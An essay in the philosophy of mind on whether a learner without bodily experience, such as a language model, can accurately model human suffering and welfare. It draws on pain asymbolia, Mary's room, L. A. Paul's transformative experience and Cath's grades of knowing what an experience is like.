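# Can a learner without bodily experience build accurate models of human suffering and welfare?

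## The question and the argument behind it

Whether a machine can understand human suffering without having suffered is a question in the philosophy of mind. It also matters in practice, because AI systems now advise people about illness, money and grief, and some help professionals make decisions about other people's lives. On one philosophical view, nobody can understand pain or grief without having felt them. If that is right, a system that has learned only from text and data lacks something it needs to judge what is good or bad for a person.

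An AI system that has never felt pain might have to choose treatment for a hospital patient with advanced cancer who cannot speak, write or signal yes or no after a stroke. She left no instructions, and nobody can reach her family. Chemotherapy carries a high chance of killing her within two weeks and a small chance of giving her years. Palliative treatment alone would ease her pain, but she would very probably die in about six months. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, describes nearly the same choice and concludes that a system without first-person experience of human interests is likely to misjudge what is at stake, even if it can estimate the odds of survival.

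### Suffering and the two sides of pain

Suffering here means unpleasant experience that the person having it does not want, including grief, dread and nausea as well as bodily pain. Some philosophers use the word more widely, for any serious damage to a person's life or powers, felt or not, so that a man could suffer from a plot against him that he never hears of. The narrower sense suits this question better because the doubt is about whether a machine could accurately model feelings, not whether it could record a broken leg or a lost job.

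Pain and suffering also differ. A pain has a sensory side (where it is, how strong, whether it burns or stabs) and is nearly always unpleasant as well. The best-known evidence that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to certain parts of the brain. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the clinical record, which begins with a 1928 case report by Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel. People with asymbolia smile or laugh when an examiner pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body for more. One patient in the 1930s told the doctors that it hurt a bit but "it doesn't bother me".

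In the most careful study, from 1988, the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues tested six such patients with heat, heavy pressure, pinpricks and threatened slaps. None groaned or complained. The researchers also gave three of the patients an electric current, raising it until the patient called it painful and then until the patient called it intolerable. These three first reported pain at an average of 5.1 milliamperes, against 3.9 in five healthy people, a fairly small difference. But their endurance, a measure of the gap between "painful" and "intolerable", was more than 600 per cent greater than that of the healthy people. Three patients are very few, but one would expect these results if they noticed pain at roughly the usual point and then did not much mind it.

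Philosophers disagree about what people with pain asymbolia lack. Nikola Grahek, who made the condition famous among philosophers, took it to be pain without painfulness. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book, *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, notes that these patients can still tell where their pain is and how it changes over time. Colin Klein thinks instead that they have stopped caring about their bodies. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) points out that observers also describe such patients as indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks. Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain at all. Many had brain damage that also impaired their grasp of language, so their saying "it hurts" is unreliable evidence, and two of them said they remembered the examiner inflicting pain but had not felt it.

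That caution about testimony seems fair, but the distinction does not rest on asymbolia alone. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes patients who underwent lobotomy for chronic pain and afterwards said that the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Low doses of morphine can also dull the emotional response without affecting the sensory side. Gerrans also warns against picturing two separate compartments in the brain, since social rejection, which injures no tissue, can activate sensory areas as well as emotional ones. The sensory and emotional sides are therefore parts of one process, though they can vary a good deal independently. A model of suffering needs to capture the unpleasantness. A monitor that tracked only signals of bodily damage would give an asymbolic patient and an ordinary one the same score, and would be badly wrong about one of them.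 Asymbolia can follow a stroke, so this problem may even apply to the silent patient.

### What an accurate model would have to match

Welfare, a broader notion than suffering, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts their answers into three groups.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of an experience depends on its intensity and duration, so one could in principle write the welfare in a stretch of life as $W = \int p(t)\,dt$, where $p(t)$ is how pleasant (above zero) or painful (below zero) each moment is. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Most add that the wants should be informed, because people can want things out of ignorance or addiction.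 Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

What counts as an accurate model depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, an accurate model of the silent patient correctly represents how two weeks of chemotherapy and six months of decline would feel to her. A desire theorist needs to know what she wanted. She may have cared more about a granddaughter's wedding in the spring than about any amount of nausea, and her old letters might be better evidence of that than a vivid sense of nausea. On an objective list theory, months spent with friends count in their own right. A model could therefore be accurate by one standard and poor by another, and the demand for first-hand experience looks strongest if welfare consists only of feeling.

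It does not disappear elsewhere, though. The entry describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. His desire is uninformed, and part of what he lacks may be experience of those lives. John Stuart Mill explicitly required that the "competent judges" who rank two kinds of pleasure have experienced both. Applied to the hospital case, this test would disqualify most oncologists as well as the machine.

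Whichever theory is true, researchers have no instrument that measures welfare directly. They rely mostly on self-report, a person's own rating or description of how they feel or how their life is going. For example, a nurse may ask a patient to rate their pain from 0 to 10. In surveys, people often rate their life as a whole, and *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) gives the wording of the two most common questions. For one, the Cantril ladder, respondents imagine a ladder from the worst possible life for them, at 0, to the best possible, at 10, and say which step they stand on. For the other, they say how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days.

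The case for trusting people's answers about their own pain starts from a contrast in Dretske's *The Epistemology of Pain*. A person can have cancer without being aware of it, but a pain that nobody is aware of does not hurt, and on Dretske's view it is not a pain. So an adult who is in pain and understands what awareness is can know about the pain unusually well. This does not extend to chickens and babies, which Dretske thinks feel pain without knowing that it is pain, and which cannot report it. Even an adult who knows that something hurts does not thereby know that the pain is a seven on a rating scale.

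Ratings of a whole life are less reliable. In 2023, the Global Flourishing Study asked the same people in 22 countries both the satisfaction question and the ladder question, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.56 across individuals (1 would be perfect agreement). The country rankings matched about as loosely, with Egypt near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Differences in how people read the two questions can't fully explain this, because rankings from the same satisfaction question also differed between surveys. Estimates of how life circumstances affect the answers held up better than the rankings, so a model that predicts people's ratings from their circumstances draws on the more reliable kind of finding. But when such a model is wrong, part of the error may be in the rating.

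Life satisfaction is not a neutral measure of welfare either. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that treating it as welfare means adopting a desire theory, on which welfare consists in getting what one wants for one's life as a whole. A hedonist will object that people can report being satisfied with their lives despite a good deal of daily misery. Self-report remains the usual standard because the alternatives, such as a doctor's estimate or a brain scan, are credible largely because they agree with what people say they feel.

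### Bodies, sensors and feelings

A body, sensors and a capacity for feeling are three separate things that a machine might lack, but people who doubt that machines can understand suffering often treat them as one. Stewart (2024), for instance, locates the difference between humans and AI in the central nervous system, which immerses people in physical reality and lets them feel pain and joy. A warehouse robot has a body and may have pressure sensors that stop its arm before a joint breaks, yet few people think it feels anything. A patient under general anaesthetic has a living body with intact nerves but temporarily feels nothing. If understanding requires experience, then a machine must be able to feel, and giving a language model cameras and temperature sensors would not by itself meet that requirement.

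The computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued in 1997 that machines might come to have some feelings, but that these would probably differ from human ones because machines and humans have different bodies and brains. Whether any artificial system feels anything is a separate dispute. The learner here has, by assumption, never felt human pain.

A language model is an obvious example of such a learner. It starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. As it processes an enormous body of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If the piece that comes next had probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is tiny. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, over trillions of pieces of text. To predict the words in a sentence about someone whose morphine has worn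 off, the model has to pick up regularities about morphine and about people in pain. Developers then train it further to answer questions. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that score well. Human feeling therefore shapes the model indirectly, without the model being hurt, because people who have suffered wrote much of the text and people who have known pain and grief rate the answers.

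### The argument and its four tasks

The argument against such a learner has four premises:

1. Acting well for people requires an accurate model of their suffering.
2. An accurate model of suffering requires knowing what suffering is like.
3. Knowing what suffering is like requires having felt it, or something close to it.
4. The learner has felt neither.

If these premises are true, the learner cannot act well for people. The reasoning is valid, and the fourth premise holds by assumption, so any weakness must lie in the first three. The third has the longest philosophical history. It draws on Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance and on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. In *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Atiq (2026) describes Russell's idea as a kind of knowledge that sense experience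 gives and that does not consist in knowing truths.

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* comes close to defending the argument premise by premise. Doctors who fall ill gain little new technical knowledge, but they learn what it feels like to be a patient. Doctors who have not had a patient's illness can still extrapolate from similar experiences of their own. On this view, a machine has no such experiences to extrapolate from, and nobody has shown how else to supply the missing information. The paper does not claim to prove that it can't be done. Its main example is a 2022 program that recommended decisions in clinical ethics based on 20 parameters. The program's critics said nobody had shown that it worked outside its training setting. One small program is weak evidence about what machines in general can learn.

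The third premise also depends heavily on what "something close" means. If it means the same illness, the premise rules out nearly every cancer specialist. If any unpleasant feeling counts, the premise rules out only a being that has never felt anything bad, and it is unclear why so loose a resemblance would matter so much.

The larger problem is that "accurate model" covers at least four different abilities. The simplest is predicting what a person would report, for example that a drug would leave her nauseous for days and that she would rate the nausea at seven. One can check a prediction against reports without asking how the predictor arrived at it. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* grants that narrow predictive accuracy may not need empathy at all. This is a large concession, because the second premise then depends on the other three abilities.

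Grasping badness means understanding the nausea as a reason to spare her, as well as a number on a chart. Asymbolia complicates any simple link between this understanding and experience. The patients had ordinary pains before their strokes, according to The Philosophers' Magazine, yet Klein holds that they can no longer conceive of why cuts and burns are bad. If Klein is right, having felt pain is not enough to grasp its badness, though it might still be necessary.

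The cancer case mainly tests weighing. Someone has to compare a probable death within two weeks with a small chance of living for years, and judge how much worse it would be to err in one direction than the other. Two advisers could agree on every probability and every expected pain score and still recommend different treatments. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient faces the same difficulty.

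A system could predict, grasp and weigh suffering correctly and still not be moved to act. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, argues that people may care too little about others' suffering because they are not acquainted with it, and that empathic distress comes close to supplying that acquaintance. How much a machine needs to care depends on its job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes a care assistant from uses such as psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients do better when they feel that someone truly cares about them. The silent patient's doctors might reasonably accept advice from a system that cares about nothing, as long as they care about her themselves.

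## What it takes to know what an experience is like

The third premise was that nobody knows what suffering is like without having felt it or something close to it. People make similar claims about falling in love, going to war and seeing colour. Philosophers have argued most about colour, because it is a simple example, and much of what they say also applies to pain.

### Acquaintance and description

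The usual starting point is a distinction Russell drew in 1911 in *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description*. A person has acquaintance with a thing when they are directly aware of it, and knows it by description when they know only that exactly one thing fits some phrase. Before an election, for example, anyone can know that the candidate with the most votes will win without knowing who that will be. Russell's 1912 chapter of the same title uses the example of a brown table. Someone looking at the table has acquaintance with its colour. They can learn truths about the shade, such as that it is rather dark, without knowing the colour itself any better. They know the table only by description, as the physical object that causes what they see and touch.

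Russell thought people could know pleasure and pain by acquaintance, but only their own. They know other minds by description, through how other bodies look and sound. A nurse who watches a patient grip the bed rail has to infer the pain, and she is no more directly aware of it than a machine reading the chart. If judging pain accurately required acquaintance with the pain being judged, people could accurately judge only their own.

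He nonetheless wrote that without acquaintance with their own minds, people could not imagine other minds or discover that there are any. He also held a stronger principle, that a person can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything it is composed of. People who never met Bismarck can understand a statement about him because they can assemble a description, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire", from ideas they already have. A learner with no experience has no such ideas, so the principle, applied strictly, implies that it cannot understand pain, tables or chancellors.

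According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that people can possess a concept by deferring to others in their language community who know more. For example, a man can say true things about his arthritis while being vague about what arthritis is. Torin Alter replies that possessing a concept in this way falls short of mastering it, and that mastering the concept of an experience may require having had the experience. A learner could make correct predictions about pain whether or not it counts as understanding the word. Bertrand Russell said that knowledge by description matters chiefly because it takes people beyond the limits of their private experience.

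### What Mary gains

In 1982, Frank Jackson published the story of Mary, a brilliant vision scientist with normal eyes who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from a black-and-white screen. In Jackson's account, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she knows everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow from it. She knows which wavelengths reach the eye from a clear sky, and how they lead a speaker's vocal cords to produce the words "the sky is blue". Most people think she learns something when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. In a survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

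Jackson used the story against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. He argued that if Mary knew every physical fact and still learned something, then some facts are not physical. What Mary was missing matters more here than whether he was right, because a learner that has never felt pain would be missing the same sort of thing. Philosophers have given four main accounts of what she was missing.

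On Jackson's early view, Mary lacked a fact about how red looks that no physical description contains. A learner without pain would likewise lack a fact about pain, and its model of suffering would be incomplete however well it performed. But the gap would not show in its predictions of behaviour. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia", Jackson argued that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no physical effects. If the hurtfulness of a burn does not cause the scream, a model can leave it out and still predict the scream. An awkward consequence is that the look of red would not cause Mary to exclaim at the tomato. Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he still took seriously the possibility that science reveals little of the world's intrinsic nature, but he no longer considered this a reason to think that Mary learns something new about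 how things are.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains know-how instead of a fact. Once she has seen red, she can imagine it, remember it and recognise it. Lewis held that knowing what red is like consists in having these abilities, while Nemirow mentioned only imagining. Experience is the best way to acquire the abilities, but Lewis allowed that brain surgery or magic could in principle produce them. A learner without pain would be unable to call pain to mind, or to recognise it if it occurred.

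That inability could affect predictions. Lewis's 1983 list included predicting one's own behaviour by imaginative experiments, which people often do. A nurse wondering whether she could get through a night shift with a migraine pictures it and notices how she reacts. Someone who cannot do this lacks one method of prediction but may have others. A learner that has records of a thousand nurses who worked through migraines might predict the outcome better than she does, even if it cannot imagine the shift.

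Critics of the ability account argue that a person can have the knowledge without the abilities, and vice versa. Someone with no visual imagination surely knows what green looks like while staring at a green wall. Earl Conee's character Martha can visualise any shade between two she has seen, and she has heard that cherry red lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, but she does not know what cherry red is like until she visualises it. Memory of pain raises a further difficulty. Yuri Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, reports a remark by Montero, who can remember that labour pains hurt but not what they felt like. If she is typical, some people who have suffered something later remember only a fact about it, which a learner could get from a book.

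Conee argues that Mary gains acquaintance, a kind of knowledge he separates from both facts and abilities. On his account, knowing what red is like means having the experience and noticing it. Mary may therefore have already known every truth about red, including when people see it and what they say about it. Likewise, a learner that has never felt pain need not lack any truth about it, so its predictions need not be less accurate.

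In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye argue that acquaintance with an experience is necessary for knowing what it is like, but not enough. They imagine a Mary who has worn colour-blocking lenses since birth. On her thirtieth birthday the lenses dissolve, and she wakes in a room she painted herself. If someone had mislabelled the paint cans, she might look at green, think that this is what red is like, and be wrong. To know what red is like, she needs a true answer that rests on her acquaintance with red. They also argue that there was no thought she was unable to have before the lenses dissolved.

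Duncan, in *Experience is Knowledge*, goes further and counts the experience itself as knowledge. He thinks that someone who feels a sharp pain in the knee already knows it by feeling it. But he is willing to grant that a person could form reliable beliefs about the world without experience playing a part. He discusses Ned Block's imaginary case of superblindsight, in which facts about objects in the blind part of someone's visual field pop into their thoughts.

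Most physicalists say that Mary comes to know a fact she already knew, but under a new concept. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew about a certain brain state, and now she can think of it as *this* while having it. A learner that had never felt pain would lack one way of thinking about pain. But the state has the same causes and effects however anyone thinks of it, so a learner that knew it under a physical concept could in principle derive the same predictions as one that had felt it.

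Having the new concept does not tell a person what other people are experiencing. In Nida-Rümelin's example, Marianna leaves a black-and-white home for a place full of abstract paintings and coloured furniture. She has now seen red, blue, green and yellow, but she has never seen the sky. Shown four coloured slides, she cannot tell which one matches how the sky looks to other people, and she might guess red. Similarly, someone who has had both shingles and kidney stones knows what each pain is like, but needs evidence to tell which one a groaning stranger has.

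### Why a real learner is not Mary

Mary's ignorance need not make her predictions less accurate on any of these accounts. This is mostly because Jackson stipulated that she knows all the physical facts, including those about what produces speech and movement, which are physical events. Herbert Feigl made a similar point in 1958 with a Martian who has no feelings of compassion or piety and watches humans commemorate the armistice. If human behaviour is fully predictable, Feigl wrote, the Martian could predict every response, including every word, but would still lack the acquaintance on which empathy depends.

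This is a serious setback for the argument against the machine. A learner in Mary's position, but with pain in place of colour, could predict how a patient would rate her nausea tomorrow and whether she would ask to stop treatment. It could even help with the hospital patient who cannot speak, since it would know what she would say if she could. For prediction, then, Mary is a counterexample to the second premise, that an accurate model requires knowing what suffering is like.

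No real learner has as much information as Mary, though. She has a completed science, whereas a language model has what people happened to write down. It may have only a page of notes about a particular patient. Many people never write about what they feel, and those who do are probably more articulate than average. Complete information would make imagination unnecessary, but when information is patchy, people often fill the gaps by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A learner that cannot do this has to extrapolate from other cases, and only testing can show how well it does so.

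In one respect, however, the learner has better material than Mary. She knows the results of psychological experiments only as far as scientists can state them without words for how things feel, whereas a language model has read huge numbers of people describing how things feel. In 1925, C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could see the structure of ammonia but could not work out that it would smell of anything unless somebody told him.

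A learner that has never felt anything is further from knowing what pain is like than Mary is from knowing what red is like, because Mary has had other experiences. She has seen grey, and presumably she has been hungry and bored. Knut Nordby, a real specialist in colour vision who saw no colour, also lacked only one kind of experience among many. A Mary who had never felt pain would be a closer comparison for the learner, as would people born blind, but even they feel many other things.

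### Paul on experiences that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul has applied the lesson of Mary to ordinary people's decisions, and her conclusions cast doubt on human advisers as well as machines. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, explains that Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person so much that even their core preferences may be different afterwards. For Paul, a first taste of durian is epistemically transformative because the fruit is unlike most others, while tasting one more strawberry is not, because it is not a new kind of experience. She thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways. Kind notes that events nobody chooses, such as the death of a child or a traumatic injury, also seem to be transformative in both ways.

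Paul's claim extends from knowledge to value. On the standard theory of rational choice, the expected value of an option is

$$V = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible outcome and $v_i$ is how good or bad that outcome would be. A couple deciding whether to have a child can look up many of the probabilities. But Paul argues that if they cannot know what having a child is like, they cannot put any figure on $v_i$, not even a rough one. Parenthood may also change what they care about, so a figure that suits them now may not suit them later.

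Paul also writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what it is like to be an impoverished woman in Ethiopia, and that she cannot know what it is like to be him if she has never left her village. If this were strictly true, judges, aid workers and most doctors would be acting for other people without knowing how good or bad the results will be for those people. Some may accept that, but it is also a reason to suspect the claim is too strong.

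### Cath's gold, silver and bronze

In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath (2018) thinks that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. He starts from how people talk. Knowing when a game begins means knowing the answer to a question, which one can learn by asking somebody. "What is it like to go to war?" looks like the same sort of question. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran, wrote a book to answer it for people who have never fought, including the politicians who decide whether to send others. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. It would be odd to say she has learned nothing about what war is like, though many people would hesitate to say flatly that she knows.

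Cath therefore distinguishes three grades of knowing what it is like to go to war. At each grade, a person has some feeling in mind and knows that going to war can feel that way. The grades differ in where the person's idea of that feeling comes from.

- **Gold:** it comes from attending to their own experience of war.
- **Silver:** it comes from attending to other experiences of their own that are similar in relevant ways. An ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured and sometimes violent people could have this.
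- **Bronze:** it does not come from any such experience. They know true statements about how war feels from testimony, books or theories.

By talking, veterans can pass on bronze knowledge and help the ambulance officer towards silver by telling her which of her memories resemble combat and which do not. They cannot pass on gold knowledge this way, because they cannot pass on their experiences. Knowledge also varies within a grade. A civilian who has read about comradeship and elation as well as guilt and shame knows more of what war is like than one who has read only about guilt and shame.

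Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, adds a platinum grade for what a person knows during the experience. He also treats the ranking more loosely. On this later view, the quality of someone's knowledge depends on how well they can imagine and recognise the experience, and having had it is only the usual way to get good at this. A person who has often been in a room but can barely form mental images may picture it less well than a good visualiser who has seen one photograph of it. Even first-hand knowledge can be poor at first, as in the case of Ms Scarlet, which Cath borrows from Andrew Lee. She sees a hundred labelled shades of red for five minutes a day. Without the labels, she is bad at picking out scarlet after the first session, but she improves with each day of practice.

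These grades of knowledge reveal a weakness in Paul's argument about parenthood. The argument has two premises: that only parents know what having a child is like, and that nobody can even roughly judge the value of having a child without knowing this. If "knowing" means gold knowledge, the first premise is trivially true, but the second is doubtful because someone who has helped to bring up younger siblings has plenty of similar experience to draw on. If silver knowledge counts, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false because people without children can have silver knowledge. Cath concludes that no single meaning of "knowing" makes both premises plausible.

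The argument against the machine has a similar weakness. Its third premise is plainly true of gold knowledge, but requiring gold knowledge would rule out most doctors too. The words "or something close to it" avoid this problem by allowing silver knowledge as well. Whether an accurate model requires at least silver knowledge is still an open question. Cath's reply to Paul does not settle it, because he defends rough judgements of value by people with a lot of silver knowledge, and a learner that has felt nothing can have only bronze.

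But bronze knowledge can include statements about value. Parents say how much having children has meant to them, and patients say whether they would go through a treatment again. A learner that collected enough of these statements could use other people's valuations to fill in $v_i$. Paul would object that people grasp the value of an experience through first-personal imagination, and an average may be badly wrong for a particular couple. Still, an estimate based on other people's valuations, with a known margin of error, is better than no estimate.

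Silver knowledge is also prone to projection. In one of Cath's examples, Marama has been caving and assumes that it feels much the same to Bill, not realising that he has claustrophobia. In 2017 an Australian charity had chief executives wear virtual reality headsets to simulate homelessness. The executives knew that it would soon be over and that they could stop at any time. People can come away from such an exercise with false beliefs. A learner with no reactions of its own cannot project them onto anyone, but it may wrongly assume that a patient feels what most people who wrote about the illness felt.

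### Kind's scaffolding

Kind proposes that people can work out what an unfamiliar experience is like through imaginative scaffolding, which means starting from a familiar experience and adding to it, taking things away or altering parts of it. Someone who has hiked elsewhere in the Joshua Tree desert, and has seen pictures of an oasis, can work out fairly well what it would be like to hike to one there. Thomas Nagel considered the same procedure and thought it would fail for bats. If he imagined himself with webbed arms and poor eyesight, he would learn only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Kind doubts that human beings are as closed off from each other as they are from bats.

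Her main example is love for one's own child. Most people without children have loved a parent, a friend or a dog. These loves differ from parental love, but hikes differ from each other too, and a difference alone does not make an experience impossible to imagine. She recommends breaking a large experience into smaller parts and imagining those. She also thinks that people give up too soon. Imagining is a skill, and few prospective parents practise it for more than a few minutes, whereas her son needed hundreds of attempts or more to learn a trick serve at table tennis. As evidence of what skilled people can do, she cites Nikola Tesla, who said he could build and run a device in his head and then give workmen the measurements, and Temple Grandin, who test-runs livestock equipment in her imagination from a cow's point of view. Grandin's designs worked even though animal handlers had doubted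 them.

These cases give Kind less support than she needs. Tesla and Grandin could check what they had imagined by building it, but there is no comparable check on an imagined feeling. A few people in her audiences said that they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children and had got it about right, but they were judging from memory. Kind admits that she does not know whether scaffolding produces the same feeling or only a similar one. She also concedes that Mary may be an exception, because colours seem to have no parts to build with. Paul Churchland has suggested that colours might have parts, as chords do. Trained musicians can pick out the notes in a chord that untrained listeners hear as one sound, and they can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes.

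Nagel said that experience provides the basic material for imagination, so a learner that has never had any experience has no material to add to or subtract from. It can still combine descriptions. For example, it can use what people write about losing a friend and about being responsible for a child to work out what someone who had lost a child would probably write. It can also learn how experiences relate to one another, just as a person who had never seen any shade of red could learn that cherry red lies between burgundy and fire red. The learner could gain a great deal of bronze knowledge in these ways, but it could not gain silver knowledge.

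How serious the lack is depends partly on what suffering consists of. Cath and Kind both consider the possibility that some experiences are simple, so that nobody can construct them from other experiences. Suppose unpleasantness is one of these. Anyone who has had toothache already knows it, and can partly imagine the pain of kidney stones by changing the location, strength and duration. "Something close to it" would then have a definite meaning, since all suffering would share this quality. The third premise would also be stronger, because the learner would lack the one element common to every case, while a healthy doctor would lack only some details of what her patient's illness is like.

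### Grief for a child

Grief is harder to place on this scale than pain, because it does not feel just one way. As Cath points out, an experience like grief consists of many smaller ones, which nobody has all at once. Even people who have lived through grief recall it piece by piece and fill in the rest from facts they know about it.

A mother whose nine-year-old son died three years ago has gold knowledge. When she says that the worst part is waking up and remembering, she is drawing on her own mornings, and on a morning when it happens again her knowledge is platinum. But she knows her own grief best. Her husband may have felt mostly anger, and the parents of a soldier who died at thirty may miss things that she never had. If she assumes that they all feel as she did, she makes the same mistake as Marama. In thirty years she may also, like Montero with labour pains, remember that the first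 weeks were unbearable but be unable to bring the feeling back.

A man who has lost his closest friend has silver knowledge. He has had the same moment on waking, and he has picked up the phone to tell his friend something before remembering. To get closer to what the mother feels, he has to add the guilt of not having protected someone who depended on him, and the birthdays on which the boy would have turned ten, eleven and twelve. He can draw on smaller guilts of his own to imagine hers, and she can correct his mistakes. He is most likely to be wrong where it doesn't occur to him that her experience might differ from his. For example, if he was back at work within a month, he may expect the same of her.

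A third person has never lost anyone but has read many memoirs by bereaved parents. She may know that some of them dread being asked how many children they have, and that some felt relief when their child died after a long illness and were then ashamed of it. What she knows from reading alone is bronze knowledge. In practice, she will have missed people and felt ashamed herself, so some of her knowledge will be silver.

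A language model that has felt nothing has only bronze knowledge. If it has learned from thousands of such accounts, it may know the range of parents' grief better than the mother does, including forms she never felt. An employer deciding how much leave to offer bereaved parents might learn more from the model than from her. But the model cannot think of any of those mornings as feeling like *this*, and the mother may well want to talk to someone who can.

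## Whether the badness of suffering can be grasped without feeling it

The bereaved mother knows how her mornings feel, and she knows without being persuaded that they are bad. Several philosophers think that people learn the badness of suffering by feeling it, or that they care when others suffer because they have felt it themselves. If so, a learner that has felt nothing might describe suffering in detail without grasping why anyone should relieve it.

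Arguments of this kind can support three different conclusions: that the learner lacks some knowledge, that it lacks moral agency (the capacity to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does), or that its judgements about people's welfare are wrong. A learner could lack both the knowledge and the agency and still judge accurately. A doctor who has never had shingles may choose the best treatment for it, and nurses rely on dosage calculators, which are not moral agents. The doctors treating the cancer patient who cannot speak mainly need to know whether the advice they get about her is right.

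### What a first pain teaches

Mary seemed to learn something about colour when she first saw red. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, makes a similar claim about value. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, gives a suitable example: a scientist with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition in which a person has felt little or no bodily pain since birth. She knows everything about the physiology of pain, cures herself and then burns her hand. The argument about value has three steps:

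1. Someone who has never felt pain can know every physical fact about it.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns why it is bad and why people should not inflict it on each other.
3. So knowing the physical facts did not give her this knowledge of value.

A learner that never feels anything would never acquire it.

Kahane developed the argument for a debate in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true, and suggested that it might also count against physicalism. One reply is that there are no moral facts for the scientist to learn. David Chalmers has written that people can deny moral facts but cannot deny that they have experiences. Kahane finds this odd, because the badness of pain seems as hard to deny as the feeling itself. Mørch raises another possibility, that the scientist learns no new fact but gains a new way of condemning or forbidding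 pain.

The second step is about why pain is bad. A claim that the scientist had no idea *that* pain is bad until she burned her hand would be much harder to believe, because her patients could have told her. If she trusted them about where it hurt, she had no obvious reason to distrust them when they said it was awful. Most people know that carbon monoxide is deadly in the same way, because others have told them.

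She could also have inferred it from what people give up to avoid pain. Mørch points out that people take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless, so they can't only be trying to prevent injury. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, imagines a torturer who drills into a man's tooth for two minutes after promising to repair the tooth and erase the memory. Most people would still pay a lot to avoid this. An observer who knew how much they would pay would know roughly how bad they expected the drilling to be.

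Avoidance is imperfect evidence, though. An observer who infers that something is bad for people because they avoid it must assume that what people avoid for its own sake is usually bad for them. Someone in pain may not need that assumption. Some people also suffer without doing anything about it. Mørch considers a paralysed person who feels pain but has stopped trying to relieve it, having come to believe that no movement or mental trick will help. An observer who went only by efforts to avoid pain would wrongly conclude that this person and the silent cancer patient were fine. Testimony can correct the error if others who were in the same condition have recovered enough to describe it.

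After the burn, the scientist may well understand something she had previously taken on trust. Her position before the burn was like that of a passenger who hears from an engineer that a plane is unsafe. The engineer can see the crack in the wing and the passenger can't, but both know enough to refuse to fly. The scientist now sees why her patients wanted relief so badly, but this gives her no reason to rank their treatments differently if she already believed what they told her. She also learns very little from one burn about how bad months of nausea would be compared with missing a granddaughter's wedding. At most, then, a learner that has never felt pain lacks an understanding of why pain is bad, but its judgements could still be correct.

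### Why people avoid pain

Mørch's own argument is about behaviour rather than value. If the scientist burned her hand, she would think "so this is what pain is like" and also "now I understand why people try to avoid it". Mørch thinks this understanding has two features that no physical knowledge has.

Someone who knows how pain feels does not go on to ask why people avoid it. Physics, by contrast, can explain the laws of chemistry, but nobody can say why the most basic laws of physics hold. Knowing how pain feels also makes it possible to predict behaviour without induction (generalising from repeated observations). Mørch imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and does not know that people avoid it. After stepping on a sharp nail once, she can predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling in future unless they have some reason not to.

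Mørch concludes that people can know some explanatory facts only through experience, and that these facts are not physical. The argument depends on whether pain makes people try to escape it because of how it feels. In support, Mørch notes that if pain works this way, nobody can conceive of intense pain making people want more of it for its own sake. But anyone can conceive of billiard balls passing through each other. A sceptic might say that evolution simply built the association between pain and escape into Maya's brain, much as infants seem to expect objects not to act on each other at a distance. Mørch replies that people can imagine action at a distance if they try, and that the infants' expectation gives them no sense of understanding why it holds.

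Even if all this is right, a learner without feeling can learn by induction what Maya grasped at once, because it has read about millions of people trying to avoid pain. Mørch also thinks the argument is compatible with the view that if regularities can explain a physical event, physical regularities alone can explain it. Groans and pain ratings would then be as predictable as before.

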